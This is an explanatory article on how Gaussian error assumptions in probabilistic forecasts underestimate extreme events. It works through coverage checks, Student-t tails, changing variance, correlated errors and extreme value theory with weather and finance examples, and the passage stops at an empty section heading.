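# Rare extreme events in probabilistic forecasts: tail coverage and the limits of Gaussian error assumptions

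## Predictive distributions, forecast intervals and coverage

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to every possible outcome, whereas a point forecast gives a single best guess. Weather services, insurers and bank risk departments routinely produce probabilistic forecasts. The Bank of England's quarterly inflation report also includes them (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*). Users often care most about rare outcomes, such as a river overtopping its levee or a trading loss that exhausts a bank's capital. These lie in the tail of the distribution, the part far from its centre. Many forecasting methods assume that errors follow a Gaussian (or normal) distribution, the familiar bell curve. Forecasters who make that assumption can estimate the chance of ordinary errors well and still underestimate the chance of an extreme one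 by a factor of ten, or of thousands, and the usual accuracy checks may not expose the mistake.

### One forecast and its vocabulary

A point forecast of tomorrow's highest temperature in a British town is a single number, such as 20°C. A probabilistic forecast replaces it with a predictive distribution, a function F that gives, for every temperature y, the probability F(y) that the high will be y or lower. The 97.5% quantile is the temperature that the high has a 97.5% chance of not exceeding. A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. The usual kind, the central interval, leaves equal probability on each side, so the 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile. If those quantiles are 18°C and 22°C, a high of 23°C is an exceedance, an outcome beyond a given threshold or forecast limit.

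The interval's nominal coverage is 95%, and its actual coverage is the share of outcomes that such intervals contain. One day is not enough to measure actual coverage, because even a perfect forecaster's 95% intervals miss the outcome one day in twenty. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, therefore treats the 95% as a claim that, in a large collection of such intervals, 95% should contain their outcomes.

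Britain's Met Office publishes a similar but simpler measure. It counts a temperature forecast as accurate if it comes within 2°C of the observation. Across around 120 sites in spring 2026, 95% of its next-day forecasts of the maximum were accurate (Met Office, 2026). This band has a fixed width and was not issued as a 95% interval, but its coverage is still the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Five days ahead, the same band held only 77% of outcomes, so a 95% interval at that lead time would have to be wider.

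For rarer events, engineers and hydrologists often invert the probability and quote a return period, the average time between exceedances. The best-known example is the 100-year flood, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *100 year flood*. It has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, so about 10,000 would be expected in a million years. Two such floods can occur less than 100 years apart. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one within 30 years is 26%. For the daily temperature forecast, a 99.9% interval with correct coverage would miss on average one day in a thousand, a return period of about two years and nine months.

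### The Gaussian error model

The commonest way to build a predictive distribution is to start from a point forecast and add noise:

outcome = prediction + noise,

where the noise follows a Gaussian curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square size of the errors. Every interval then comes from multiplying σ by a fixed number. The 95% interval reaches 1.96σ either side of the prediction, the 99% interval 2.58σ and the 99.9% interval 3.29σ. If the Met Office's next-day errors were Gaussian, 95% of them within 2°C would mean a σ of about 1°C, and the 99.9% interval would reach 3.3°C either way. That last step uses very little evidence. The forecaster estimates σ mostly from errors of ordinary size, and the formula supplies the probabilities of errors that may never yet have occurred.

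One reason to assume Gaussian errors is the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent influences approaches a Gaussian distribution if all have finite variance and none dominates, and a forecast error is often plausibly such a sum. Another reason is least squares, the standard method of fitting a forecasting model, which chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared errors. Under Gaussian noise with a constant σ, the log-likelihood of n observations is a constant, minus n log σ, minus the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², so the same parameters also make the data most probable. After a least-squares fit, a Gaussian error model therefore takes little extra work, with the average squared residual as an estimate of σ². Gaussian errors also keep the algebra easy. The sum of independent Gaussian errors is Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances, which yields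 closed formulas for forecasts several steps ahead.

Such formulas, conditional on a best-fitting model, were the most common source of prediction intervals when Chatfield (1998) reviewed the practice in *Prediction Intervals*. Chatfield warned that any assumption of normality needs checking. Intervals also tend to be too narrow because models often predict new data less well than their fit to old data would suggest.

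### The Student-t distribution and the limits of a 95% check

Bell-shaped curves with the same σ can have different tails. The standard alternative to the Gaussian is the Student-t distribution, which is also symmetric around its centre but has a parameter, the degrees of freedom, that controls how much probability lies in the tails. The curve is almost Gaussian when the degrees of freedom are many, but when they are few it has heavy tails, meaning that the probabilities there fall more slowly than exponentially and very large outcomes are more likely than under a Gaussian.

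A fair comparison needs equal variances. A Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has variance ν/(ν − 2) when ν is above 2, which makes the variance 3 when ν = 3. Dividing the outcome by √3 brings the variance to 1, and the cumulative distribution function becomes

F(x) = 1/2 + (1/π)[x/(1 + x²) + arctan x],

with x in units of σ. The chance of landing more than x from the centre, on either side, is 2(1 − F(x)). At x = 3, for example, the bracket is 0.3 + 1.249, so F(3) is 0.9931 and the chance of falling outside is 1.4%.

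| Distance from prediction | Chance of falling outside, Gaussian | Chance of falling outside, Student-t (3 degrees of freedom, same variance) | Student-t chance relative to Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96σ | 5% | 4.3% | 0.85 times |
| 2.58σ | 1% | 2.1% | 2 times |
| 3σ | 0.27% | 1.4% | 5 times |
| 3.29σ | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 times |
| 5σ | 6 in 10 million | 3 in 1,000 | over 5,000 times |

If a forecaster assumed Gaussian errors when the truth was this Student-t distribution, the 95% intervals would be slightly too wide, if anything. The two distributions give equal probabilities of an error beyond about 2.1σ in either direction, which is close to the edge of a 95% interval. Farther out, the ratio of the Student-t probability to the Gaussian one grows without limit. The Student-t probability of an error beyond xσ shrinks roughly as 0.42/x³, an eightfold drop for each doubling of distance,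 while the Gaussian probability falls faster than exponentially. The forecaster's 99.9% interval would cover only 98.9% of outcomes, and a correct one would have to reach about 7.5σ instead of 3.29σ.

With σ at 1°C for the British temperature forecasts, Gaussian errors would put 95% of forecasts within 2°C and the Student-t errors would put 96% there. The Met Office reported 95% in spring 2026 and 96% the previous winter. The difference between the curves is no larger than the difference between those seasons, so the published percentages do not show which curve is more accurate. The curves differ much more in how often they predict large errors. Over the 92 days of spring, 120 sites produce about 11,000 forecasts. Under the Student-t curve, some 36 of them would be wrong by more than 5°C, while under the Gaussian curve one such error would occur in roughly 160 springs.

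A t distribution with three degrees of freedom departs strongly from the Gaussian, but one with six has much the same effect. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, used six for a fat-tailed model of portfolio returns. With the same variance as the Gaussian, that distribution puts 5.3% of outcomes beyond 1.96σ. It puts about 9 in 10,000 beyond 5σ, some 1,500 times the Gaussian figure.

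Good coverage at 95% is weak evidence about coverage at 99.9%. Knowing σ exactly would not help much, because Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance, guarantees only that errors beyond 5σ have a probability of at most 4%. A modest amount of data is also too little to check coverage at 99.9%. Valentin tested a Gaussian forecaster of daily high temperature, a linear regression on the preceding 30 days with the residual variance as σ², over the 365 days of 2016. The forecasts had a small bias, but their intervals were wide enough to within a tolerance of two percentage points. A year of forecasts should produce about 18 misses at the 95% level and about a third of one miss at 99.9%, so the test provides evidence about the middle of the distribution but almost none about the far tail.

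### Coverage on average and coverage in each situation

Coverage also depends on which occasions are counted. Unconditional coverage is the share of all outcomes that fall inside the interval, and conditional coverage is the share in a particular kind of situation. Suppose temperature errors are Gaussian with a σ of 0.6°C on settled days and 1.2°C on unsettled days, and that half the days are of each kind. A constant interval of ±2°C then contains 95% of all outcomes, but it misses fewer than one in a thousand on settled days and nearly one in ten on unsettled days. Mixing calm and turbulent periods is also one cause of heavy tails. In practice, 89% of the Met Office's next-day minimum temperature forecasts were within 2°C in summer 2025, compared with 83% the following winter, a difference that a single annual figure would not show.

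In finance the problem is acute because market volatility comes in spells. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, complained that most of the literature tested only unconditional coverage, implicitly assuming constant error variance even where the data clearly violated it. Lopez simulated the consequences for value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability, such as 1% a day. Each day's variance in the simulation was 0.075, plus 0.10 times the square of the previous day's return, plus 0.85 times the previous day's variance, so the variance averaged 1.5 in the long run. One of the competing models was a Gaussian with its variance fixed at 1.5. It has the right average spread, but losses pass its 1% limit on 5% of days when the true variance doubles to 3, and on about one day in 2,000 when the variance halves. The exceedances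 therefore cluster in turbulent periods, when a bank is least able to absorb them.

The quality of a conditional forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the state of the atmosphere, μ, follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome follows a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record and issues a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Both have correct coverage on average at every level, but on days when μ is 2, the climatological 95% interval, which ends at 2.77, misses the outcome about 22% of the time. The ideal forecaster's intervals are also narrower, which Gneiting and colleagues call sharpness. They recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated, meaning statistically consistent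 with the outcomes.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts a result proved by Vovk and, separately, by Lei and Wasserman: a method that assumes nothing about the data can guarantee correct coverage in every situation only if its intervals have infinite average length. A practical substitute is to choose some groups and check coverage in each. *pintervals* (2026), which presents a software package for prediction intervals, used simulations to check coverage in four US regions. All the methods came close to nominal coverage overall, but coverage varied more across regions for intervals based on a normal distribution than for those from methods that took the grouping into account. Valentin recommends sorting forecasts by their stated uncertainty, since a model may be overconfident where its σ is smallest.

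*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a forecaster's central intervals can have the right coverage at every level even when the forecaster misjudges how often outcomes exceed a high threshold. This happens because biases in opposite directions cancel in the overall count.

### Where evidence about the tail comes from

Calculations like the Gaussian and Student-t comparison show the consequences of an assumed error shape, but they cannot establish which shape real errors have. In a simulation, the investigator chooses the true distribution and can draw as many outcomes as needed, so even coverage at 99.9% can be measured. The result applies to real forecasts only to the extent that the simulated process resembles the real one.

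Records of forecasts in practical use, such as banks' daily loss limits, weather forecasts and published economic ranges, test the whole procedure, including the judgement of the people who run it, but they contain few extremes. An accurate 1% loss limit would be exceeded on average 2.5 times in the 250 trading days of a bank regulator's test, and a 0.1% limit about once every four years. Pooling many banks or weather stations raises the count, but a market crash or a storm affects many of them at once, so the outcomes are not independent.

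Sometimes a single event provides most of the information for judging a forecast. If an outcome occurs that the forecast treated as nearly impossible, there is strong reason to doubt the forecast's assumptions, but the correct probability remains very uncertain. There is even less evidence about catastrophes with few or no precedents, so estimates of their probability have to extrapolate beyond the record. These estimates often use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models tails directly, but the data can only partly test the assumptions behind the extrapolation.

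## Why a Gaussian error model can give extremes too little probability

A Gaussian error model can give extremes too little probability because its σ is too small, which makes every interval too narrow. It can also have the wrong shape, fitting ordinary errors and failing only in the tail. Multiplying σ by a constant corrects the width but not the shape. In practice, most causes produce some of both faults.

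### Wrong width and wrong shape

Suppose that errors are Gaussian but the true σ is 1.25 times the forecaster's estimate. The 95% interval then misses 11.7% of outcomes instead of 5%, and the 99.9% interval misses 0.85%, more than eight times the stated 0.1%. An ordinary coverage check would reveal the problem, because a year of daily forecasts would produce about 43 misses at the 95% level instead of 18. Multiplying the estimated σ by 1.25 corrects every interval at once.

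When the errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, no single multiplier of σ corrects both the 95% and 99.9% intervals. Multiplying σ by 2.3 is enough to correct the 99.9% interval, but the nominal 95% interval then contains 99.5% of outcomes and is more than twice as wide as it needs to be.

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, describe separate remedies for the two faults. Both start by applying the forecasting method to successive windows of old data and recording how far each forecast fell from the later outcome. The first remedy builds a Gaussian interval from the mean and variance of these errors, which corrects a bias and a σ that is too small but keeps the Gaussian shape. The second takes the ends of the interval directly from the quantiles of the errors, with no assumption about shape. Given unlimited data from a stable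 process, the second interval has correct coverage on average even if the forecasting model is wrong. At 99.9%, however, it needs far more past errors than most forecasters have.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the central limit theorem

The simplest cause of a wrong shape is that the errors themselves have heavy tails. Bouchaud and Potters, in *Theory of Financial Risk*, list earthquake amplitudes, velocity differences in turbulent fluids and the price changes of most financial assets among the quantities that a Gaussian does not describe. Errors can also be lopsided. Chatfield notes that non-negative economic variables with steady growth tend to leave residuals skewed to the right. A symmetric interval then puts too little probability above the forecast and too much below it. Taking logarithms of the data often removes much of the skew.

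The central limit theorem is the usual justification for assuming a Gaussian, but it supports that assumption much better near the centre of a distribution than in the tail. As the number of terms in a sum grows, the probability that the sum exceeds any fixed distance from the mean approaches the Gaussian value. The number of terms needed depends on the distance, and *Everything you wanted to know about Data Analysis and Fitting* (2012) describes convergence as "extremely slow in the tails".

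The sum of 100 independent, exponentially distributed waiting times lies more than two standard deviations from its mean 4.5% of the time. This is almost exactly what a Gaussian predicts, but the Gaussian splits the probability equally between the two sides, whereas 2.8% of sums fall above this range and 1.7% below it. The sum is about 20 times as likely as the Gaussian implies to be more than five standard deviations above its mean, and about 900 times less likely to be more than five below. According to Bouchaud and Potters, the Gaussian approximation for a sum of skewed terms without heavy tails holds at distances from the mean well below (N/λ²)^(1/6) standard deviations, where N is the number of terms and λ is the skewness of each one. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, so the limit for 100 terms is only 1.7 standard deviations, and raising it to 5 takes more than 60,000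 terms.

Heavy-tailed terms are worse. A sum of independent Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom can reach an extreme value because one term is enormous while the others are ordinary. For a single error, the chance of exceeding x standard deviations is about 0.42/x³ when x is large. For a sum of N such errors, whose standard deviation is √N times as large, any of the N terms can supply the jump, so the chance is about

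N × 0.42/(x√N)³ = 0.42/(x³√N).

Summing more power-law variables makes the tail less probable, but the tail keeps the same power of x and never takes on a Gaussian shape. With a million terms, Bouchaud and Potters find the Gaussian acceptable only out to three or four standard deviations. At six standard deviations, the formula gives a probability about a thousand times the Gaussian one. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that sums of power-law variables never really reach the Gaussian. This is correct for the far tail, but the centre does converge if the variance is finite.

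The standard bound on the error of the Gaussian approximation is too loose to help with rare events. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, which *Time Asymptotics and Scaling Limits for a Nonlocal Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) restates, the cumulative probability of a standardised sum of n terms differs from the Gaussian value by at most CM/(√n σ³), where C is a constant, σ is the standard deviation of a term, and M is the average cubed size of a term's deviation. This is an absolute error. If CM/σ³ were 1, the bound for a sum of 10,000 terms would be one percentage point, which is too coarse for estimating a probability of 0.1%. For the Student-t with three degrees of freedom, M is infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound. Müller (2018), in *Refining the Central Limit Theorem Approximation via Extreme Value Theory*, proposes treating the few largest terms separately with extreme value theory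 and keeping the normal approximation for the sum of the rest.

### Variance estimated from few data

Even if every error is Gaussian, a forecaster who has to estimate σ should not issue a Gaussian forecast. Suppose there are n past observations with mean x̄ and sample standard deviation s. The next observation differs from x̄ with variance σ²(1 + 1/n), since x̄ is itself uncertain. Dividing that difference by s instead of the unknown σ gives a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, because s is sometimes much too small. *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005), a set of lecture notes, proves that the interval

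x̄ ± t·s·√((n + 1)/n)

has exactly the stated coverage when t is the matching quantile of that distribution.

With n = 10, the 99.9% prediction interval extends 5.0s either side of the sample mean, because t = 4.78 and √(1 + 1/n) = 1.049. A forecaster who treats s as the true σ extends it only 3.29s, so about 1.2% of outcomes fall outside it instead of 0.1%.

| Past observations | Correct 95% interval | Share missed by ±1.96s | Correct 99.9% interval | Share missed by ±3.29s |
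|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±3.0s | 15% | ±9.4s | 4% |
| 10 | ±2.4s | 9.4% | ±5.0s | 1.2% |
| 20 | ±2.1s | 7.1% | ±4.0s | 0.5% |
| 100 | ±2.0s | 5.4% | ±3.4s | 0.15% |

This fault comes partly from the Gaussian's width and partly from its shape. For n = 10, widening s by 21% would make the 95% interval exact. The 99.9% interval would then extend 4.0 times the original s on either side of the mean, but it would still miss 0.4% of outcomes, four times the intended 0.1%.

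The result goes back to 1908, when *The Probable Error of a Mean* examined how far the average of a small sample might lie from the true mean. For samples of ten, Student (William Gosset) compared the correct curve with a normal curve of the same standard deviation, so that only the shape differed. The two gave similar odds up to about 50 to 1. Beyond that, Student wrote, the normal curve "gives a false feeling of security". At 1.3 sample standard deviations, the correct curve gave odds of about 550 to 1, while the normal curve gave odds of thousands to 1.

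Chatfield writes that the correction makes little difference except for series shorter than about 20 observations, where other errors probably matter more anyway. This is reasonable for a 95% interval, but outcomes fall outside an uncorrected 99.9% interval from 20 observations about five times as often as they should. The correction also assumes that the errors are Gaussian, which is hard to test with a small sample. Student accepted the assumption partly because of this difficulty, since he had to choose some curve and the normal curve's properties were well known.

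### Variance that changes over time

Mixing calm and turbulent days can make the tail of the overall distribution heavier while barely changing the coverage of a Gaussian 95% interval. Suppose errors are Gaussian with σ = 1 on 90% of days and σ = 3 on the other 10%. The overall variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the standard deviation is 1.34. A Gaussian with that standard deviation has a 95% interval of ±2.63, which contains 95.4% of outcomes. Its 99.9% interval, ±4.41, misses 1.4% of outcomes. Outcomes more than four standard deviations out, beyond ±5.37, occur on 0.74% of days, about 116 times as often as under that Gaussian. Nearly all of them fall on turbulent days, when 5.37 is only 1.8σ.

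Statisticians often summarise the difference by the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for every Gaussian. For a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean it is

kurtosis = 3 × average of σ⁴ / (average of σ²)²,

which here is 3 × 9/3.24, or about 8.3. Bouchaud and Potters point out that the average of σ⁴ always exceeds the square of the average of σ² if σ varies at all, so changing variance always pushes the kurtosis above 3.

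This two-level mixture is not strictly heavy-tailed, because far enough out its density falls like that of a Gaussian with σ = 3. The tail depends on how large σ can become. If the probability of a large σ falls like exp(−σ^c), Bouchaud and Potters show that the logarithm of the outcome's probability density falls in proportion to x^(2c/(2 + c)). The outcomes therefore have an exponential tail when c = 2, where σ itself has a Gaussian tail, and a heavy tail when c is below 2.

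If σ changes in a way that the forecaster can follow, the better remedy is to forecast it. Robert Engle published a model of this kind, ARCH, in 1982, and Engle's student Tim Bollerslev generalised it to GARCH, as Econlib, an online economics library, recounts. (The letters stand for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, the last word meaning unequal variance.) In its common form,

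today's variance = ω + α × (yesterday's error)² + β × yesterday's variance.

A large error of either sign raises the next day's variance, and the last term makes the increase fade gradually. Lopez simulated returns from this equation with ω = 0.075, α = 0.10 and β = 0.85. When the variance is at its long-run average of 1.5, a return of −5 is a fall of about four standard deviations. It raises the next day's variance to 0.075 + 2.5 + 1.275 = 3.85, which widens all the intervals by 60%. The expected excess over 1.5 then shrinks by 5% a day and halves in about two weeks.

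Each day's forecast in this model is Gaussian, but the returns pooled over all days have a kurtosis of about 3.8. Real financial returns often have excess kurtosis even after a GARCH model has accounted for changing variance, so many users replace the Gaussian in the daily forecast with a Student-t distribution. GARCH also raises its variance estimate only after a shock, so the estimate is still low when the first large loss of a turbulent period arrives.

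Summing returns over longer periods brings their distribution closer to a Gaussian, but slowly. For N independent returns, the gap between the kurtosis of the sum and the Gaussian value of 3 shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Bouchaud and Potters show that the gap shrinks more slowly when variance has a long memory, as it often does in financial markets, so monthly returns can have heavier tails than the 1/N rate would suggest.

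### Uncertain parameters and uncertain models

Time-series forecasting usually requires estimating more than a mean and a variance. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* lists four sources of uncertainty: the random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process will continue as before. Standard intervals generally include only the random error, and the article reports that nominal 95% intervals from one family of models may cover only 71% to 87% of outcomes. If an underestimated σ explained the whole shortfall, it would be too small by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9.

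Uncertainty about parameters shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and Chatfield considers it a minor problem for series longer than about 50. The choice of model matters more, because a forecaster who tries many models and keeps the one that fits best will partly fit noise, so the residuals understate future errors. When Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a series of airline data, the standard deviation of the errors on new data was typically about twice that on the data used for fitting, and the ratio was larger for more complicated networks.

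Chatfield also describes David Draper's comparison of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to predict the 1990 price of oil. The forecasts often differed greatly, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to the uncertainty that remains after choosing a model. By that estimate, the σ from a single model is too small by a factor of √5, or 2.2. Even if the combined uncertainty were Gaussian with the right centre, a 95% interval from one model would cover only 62% of outcomes.

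Uncertainty about σ also changes the shape of the forecast. In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, Taleb and Cirillo (2019) consider a Gaussian whose true standard deviation is equally likely to be σ(1 + ε) or σ(1 − ε). The predictive distribution is then the average of two Gaussians, as it was for calm and turbulent days, although here σ may be constant but unknown. With ε = 0.2, errors beyond 1.96σ have a probability of 5.8% instead of 5%, while those beyond 5σ become 27 times as likely. The wider Gaussian causes this increase, and the narrower one can offset very little of it because the original probability beyond 5σ was already close to zero.

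Taleb and Cirillo then apply the argument to ε, which is also an estimate, then to the error in that estimate, and so on. If the proportional error is the same at every layer, the variance grows without limit as layers accumulate, however small the error. If each layer's error is 0.9 times the one before, starting from 0.2, the variance settles at 1.23σ² and the kurtosis at about 6.5.

The first layer has a firm basis, because the spread of s around σ follows from the sample size, as in Student's problem. The later layers depend on judgement, and the explosive result comes from assuming that errors about errors never get smaller. Taleb and Cirillo accept that a forecaster with a long track record can reasonably stop adding layers early, provided the forecaster openly states that this choice is subjective.

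### Errors with a common cause

Averaging many forecasts or measurements reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose that n errors each have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If 100 errors, each with standard deviation σ, are uncorrelated, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, it is 0.33σ, and a forecaster who assumes independence will issue 95% intervals that contain 45% of outcomes. Averaging more errors hardly helps, since the standard deviation cannot fall below 0.32σ. Student reported that chemists often estimated their error from experiments done in duplicate, and that the answer was nearly always too low because successive experiments were positively correlated.

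If the errors are jointly Gaussian, so is their average, and the forecast needs only a larger σ. The average is no longer Gaussian when the common cause acts rarely. Suppose the errors at 100 weather stations are independent with σ = 1 on most days, but on one day in a hundred an additional Gaussian shock, also with a standard deviation of 1, shifts them all together. The correlation between any two stations is only about 0.01. Using the formula above, the forecaster correctly finds that the average has a standard deviation of 0.14. The Gaussian 95% interval then looks cautious, because it contains 98.7% of outcomes. Yet the average is more than five standard deviations from its mean on about one day in 200, more than 8,000 times as often as under the Gaussian model. The forecaster cannot tell from the overall correlation, however accurately estimated, that the dependence is concentrated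 in a few days.

### Records without an extreme

The causes so far leave some trace in a long enough record, but a short record may contain no extremes at all. Suppose daily errors have a σ of 1, but each day also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shock of size 30. The shocks account for almost half of the true variance of 1.9, but 78% of 250-day records will contain none. A forecaster with such a record will estimate the variance at about 1 and find nothing wrong with the Gaussian model.

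Bouchaud and Potters give the Korean won as an example. Before the 1997 crisis, its price changes against the dollar had an extremely narrow distribution, and no one could have extrapolated from it to the falls that followed. Whether the problem was a short record or a change in the process is debatable, since the won had been indexed to the dollar. Either way, forecasters could learn little from past fluctuations about what would happen when the indexing broke down.

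Replacing the Gaussian with the empirical distribution of past errors does not solve the problem. With 120 past errors, a 99.9% interval based on empirical quantiles runs from the smallest error to the largest. If the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the 121 errors, it falls outside that range with probability 2/121, or 1.7%. It takes 1,999 past errors to bring this down to 0.1%, and even that many do not show how far outside the range the next error may fall.

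### Where a Gaussian is adequate, or too heavy

A Gaussian is often good enough for central intervals, provided that σ is estimated from errors on new data and the forecaster has corrected any bias. It is safe farther out only if the error is a sum of many independent parts, none of which dominates or has a heavy tail, and the variance is stable and well estimated. The number of heads in a thousand coin tosses meets these conditions. A toss is symmetric and has only two outcomes, so the approximation holds out to roughly 4.7 standard deviations under Bouchaud and Potters' rule for symmetric terms. Errors in forecasts of weather, prices or epidemics rarely come from such a simple process.

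A Gaussian can also give extremes too much probability. It assigns some probability to values of any size, including impossible ones such as negative heights, so for any quantity with a limit it overstates the chance of sufficiently extreme values. An error spread evenly between two bounds never lies more than 1.73σ from its centre, so a Gaussian 95% interval, which extends 1.96σ to each side, contains every outcome. The sum of twelve independent errors of this kind is very close to Gaussian in the central part of its distribution, with 4.9% of sums beyond 1.96 standard deviations. But the Gaussian probability of a sum beyond five standard deviations is about 137 times too high, and no sum can exceed six. Gaussian models can similarly overstate the chance of record heat where the upper tail of temperature is bounded.

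## Models built for the tail and how far they can extrapolate

A Gaussian error model derives the probability of an extreme error from the size of ordinary ones. Extreme value theory instead fits a separate curve to the largest observations. Two limit theorems justify the choice of curve, much as the central limit theorem justifies using a Gaussian for sums.

### The two limit theorems

The older theorem concerns block maxima, such as the highest river flow in each year. The largest of n independent outcomes is at most x only if all n are, which has probability F(x)^n when they share the distribution F. For exponential waiting times with a mean of 1, F(x) = 1 − e^(−x). The probability that the maximum is at most log n + z is then (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows. Other distributions have other limits, but if a limit exists after suitable shifting and rescaling, it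 belongs to a single family, the generalized extreme value distribution:

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − m)/b]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here m sets the location and b the scale, while the shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is.

The other theorem concerns the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold u. This approach can use more of the data, since one year may contain several large floods and another none. As u rises, the distribution of the excess approaches the generalized Pareto distribution:

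P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s is a scale and ξ is the same as for the maxima. When ξ = 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−x/s). The two formulas are closely linked. The expected number of outcomes above x in a large block is about −log G(x), and dividing its value at u + x by its value at u gives the Pareto formula with s = b + ξ(u − m).

If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite distance above the threshold, s/|ξ|. A uniform distribution has ξ = −1. The exponential distribution has ξ = 0, and the Gaussian does too in the limit of high thresholds. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and its probabilities fall like x^(−1/ξ), so a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/3. The variance is infinite if ξ is 1/2 or more.

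The basic forms of both theorems assume that outcomes are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, although versions exist for weakly dependent data. The tail must also be regular enough for a limit to exist. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, report that a large majority of well-known distributions meet this condition. A distribution whose tail falls as slowly as 1/log x does not meet it.

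### Extrapolating to a rare quantile

If a share ζ of all cases lies above u, the probability of exceeding u + x is ζ(1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to a small probability p and solving for the level gives

u + (s/ξ)[(ζ/p)^ξ − 1],

or u + s log(ζ/p) when ξ = 0. The table shows how far this level lies above u when 5% of cases exceed the threshold and s = 1.

| Probability of exceeding the level | Excess over u, ξ = −0.2 | Excess over u, ξ = 0 | Excess over u, ξ = 0.3 |
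|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| 1 in a million | 4.4 | 10.8 | 82 |

The choice of ξ makes little difference at 1 in 100. But at 1 in 10,000 the largest estimate is five times the smallest, and at 1 in a million it is almost 19 times the smallest.

Forecasters rarely know ξ well enough to choose between these columns. With k exceedances, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, so halving it takes four times as many exceedances. If 100 of 2,000 observations exceed u, and the estimates are ξ = 0.1 and s = 1, the 1-in-10,000 level lies 8.6 above u. The standard error of ξ is 0.11, and moving ξ down or up by that amount changes the 8.6 to 6.0 or 12.8. A one-standard-error change in s, about 15%, changes it by only 1.3. Errors in the two estimates tend to have opposite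 signs, which offsets part of the uncertainty, but most of what remains comes from ξ.

The uncertainty looks worse when estimating the probability of a given event. For an excess of 8.6, the same two changes in ξ give probabilities of about 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 2,700. If ξ is two standard errors below its estimate, at −0.12, the tail ends 8.3 above the threshold, so the event has probability zero. Real events can exceed such upper bounds. In June 2021, temperatures in western North America rose above the bound implied by such models fitted to earlier data.

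Even when the limiting value of ξ is known, another value may extrapolate better. A Gaussian's shape approaches its limit of zero so slowly that it is negative for practical purposes, according to Belzile and Davison (2026) in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*. Their formula for the local shape gives about −0.20 at a Gaussian's 95% quantile, −0.08 at the 99.9% quantile and −0.04 at the one-in-a-million level. The true 1-in-10,000 level is 3.7 standard deviations, and extrapolating from the 95% quantile gives 4.7 with ξ = 0 and 3.4 with the local shape.

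### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold provides more data but includes values too ordinary for the limit theorem to apply, while a high one leaves few exceedances and a large standard error. Many diagnostics rely on the fact that if excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so do excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and with scale s + ξ(v − u). The average excess is the scale divided by 1 − ξ (for ξ below 1), so a plot of average excess against threshold should become a straight line once the threshold is high enough. With ξ = 0.3 and s = 1, outcomes that pass u exceed it by 1.4 on average, and those that pass u + 10 exceed that level by 5.7 on average. Such plots are hard to read because few points remain at the high end and neighbouring estimates share most of their data.

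Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways to choose a threshold and applied most of them to summer rainfall in Padua, Italy, using 3,311 days with more than 2 mm of rain between 1878 and 2016. Several methods led to the lowest candidate threshold, 13.6 mm, which left 663 exceedances and gave ξ = 0.08 and a 100-year rainfall of 109.5 mm. Another led to 37.9 mm, which left 100 exceedances and gave ξ = 0.24 and a 100-year rainfall of 124.6 mm. That 14% difference may be tolerable for a drainage engineer, but at the 10,000-year level the same two fits give roughly 220 mm and 400 mm. The estimates diverge because the record is longer than 100 years and so constrains the 100-year level directly, while the 10,000-year level depends almost entirely on ξ.

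In Belzile and Davison's simulations, no method was best for every distribution. The threshold that gave the most accurate estimate of the 99.9% quantile usually lay between the 87% and 90% quantiles, lower than many users might expect. Belzile and Davison complain that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in the threshold once they have chosen it.

Exceedances can also depend on one another. A three-day storm is one event but can produce three exceedances, so early users of the method kept only the peak of each cluster. Belzile and Davison found that serial correlation had little effect on the choice of threshold, but that ignoring it strongly biased the estimated return levels.

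### Tails that change with conditions

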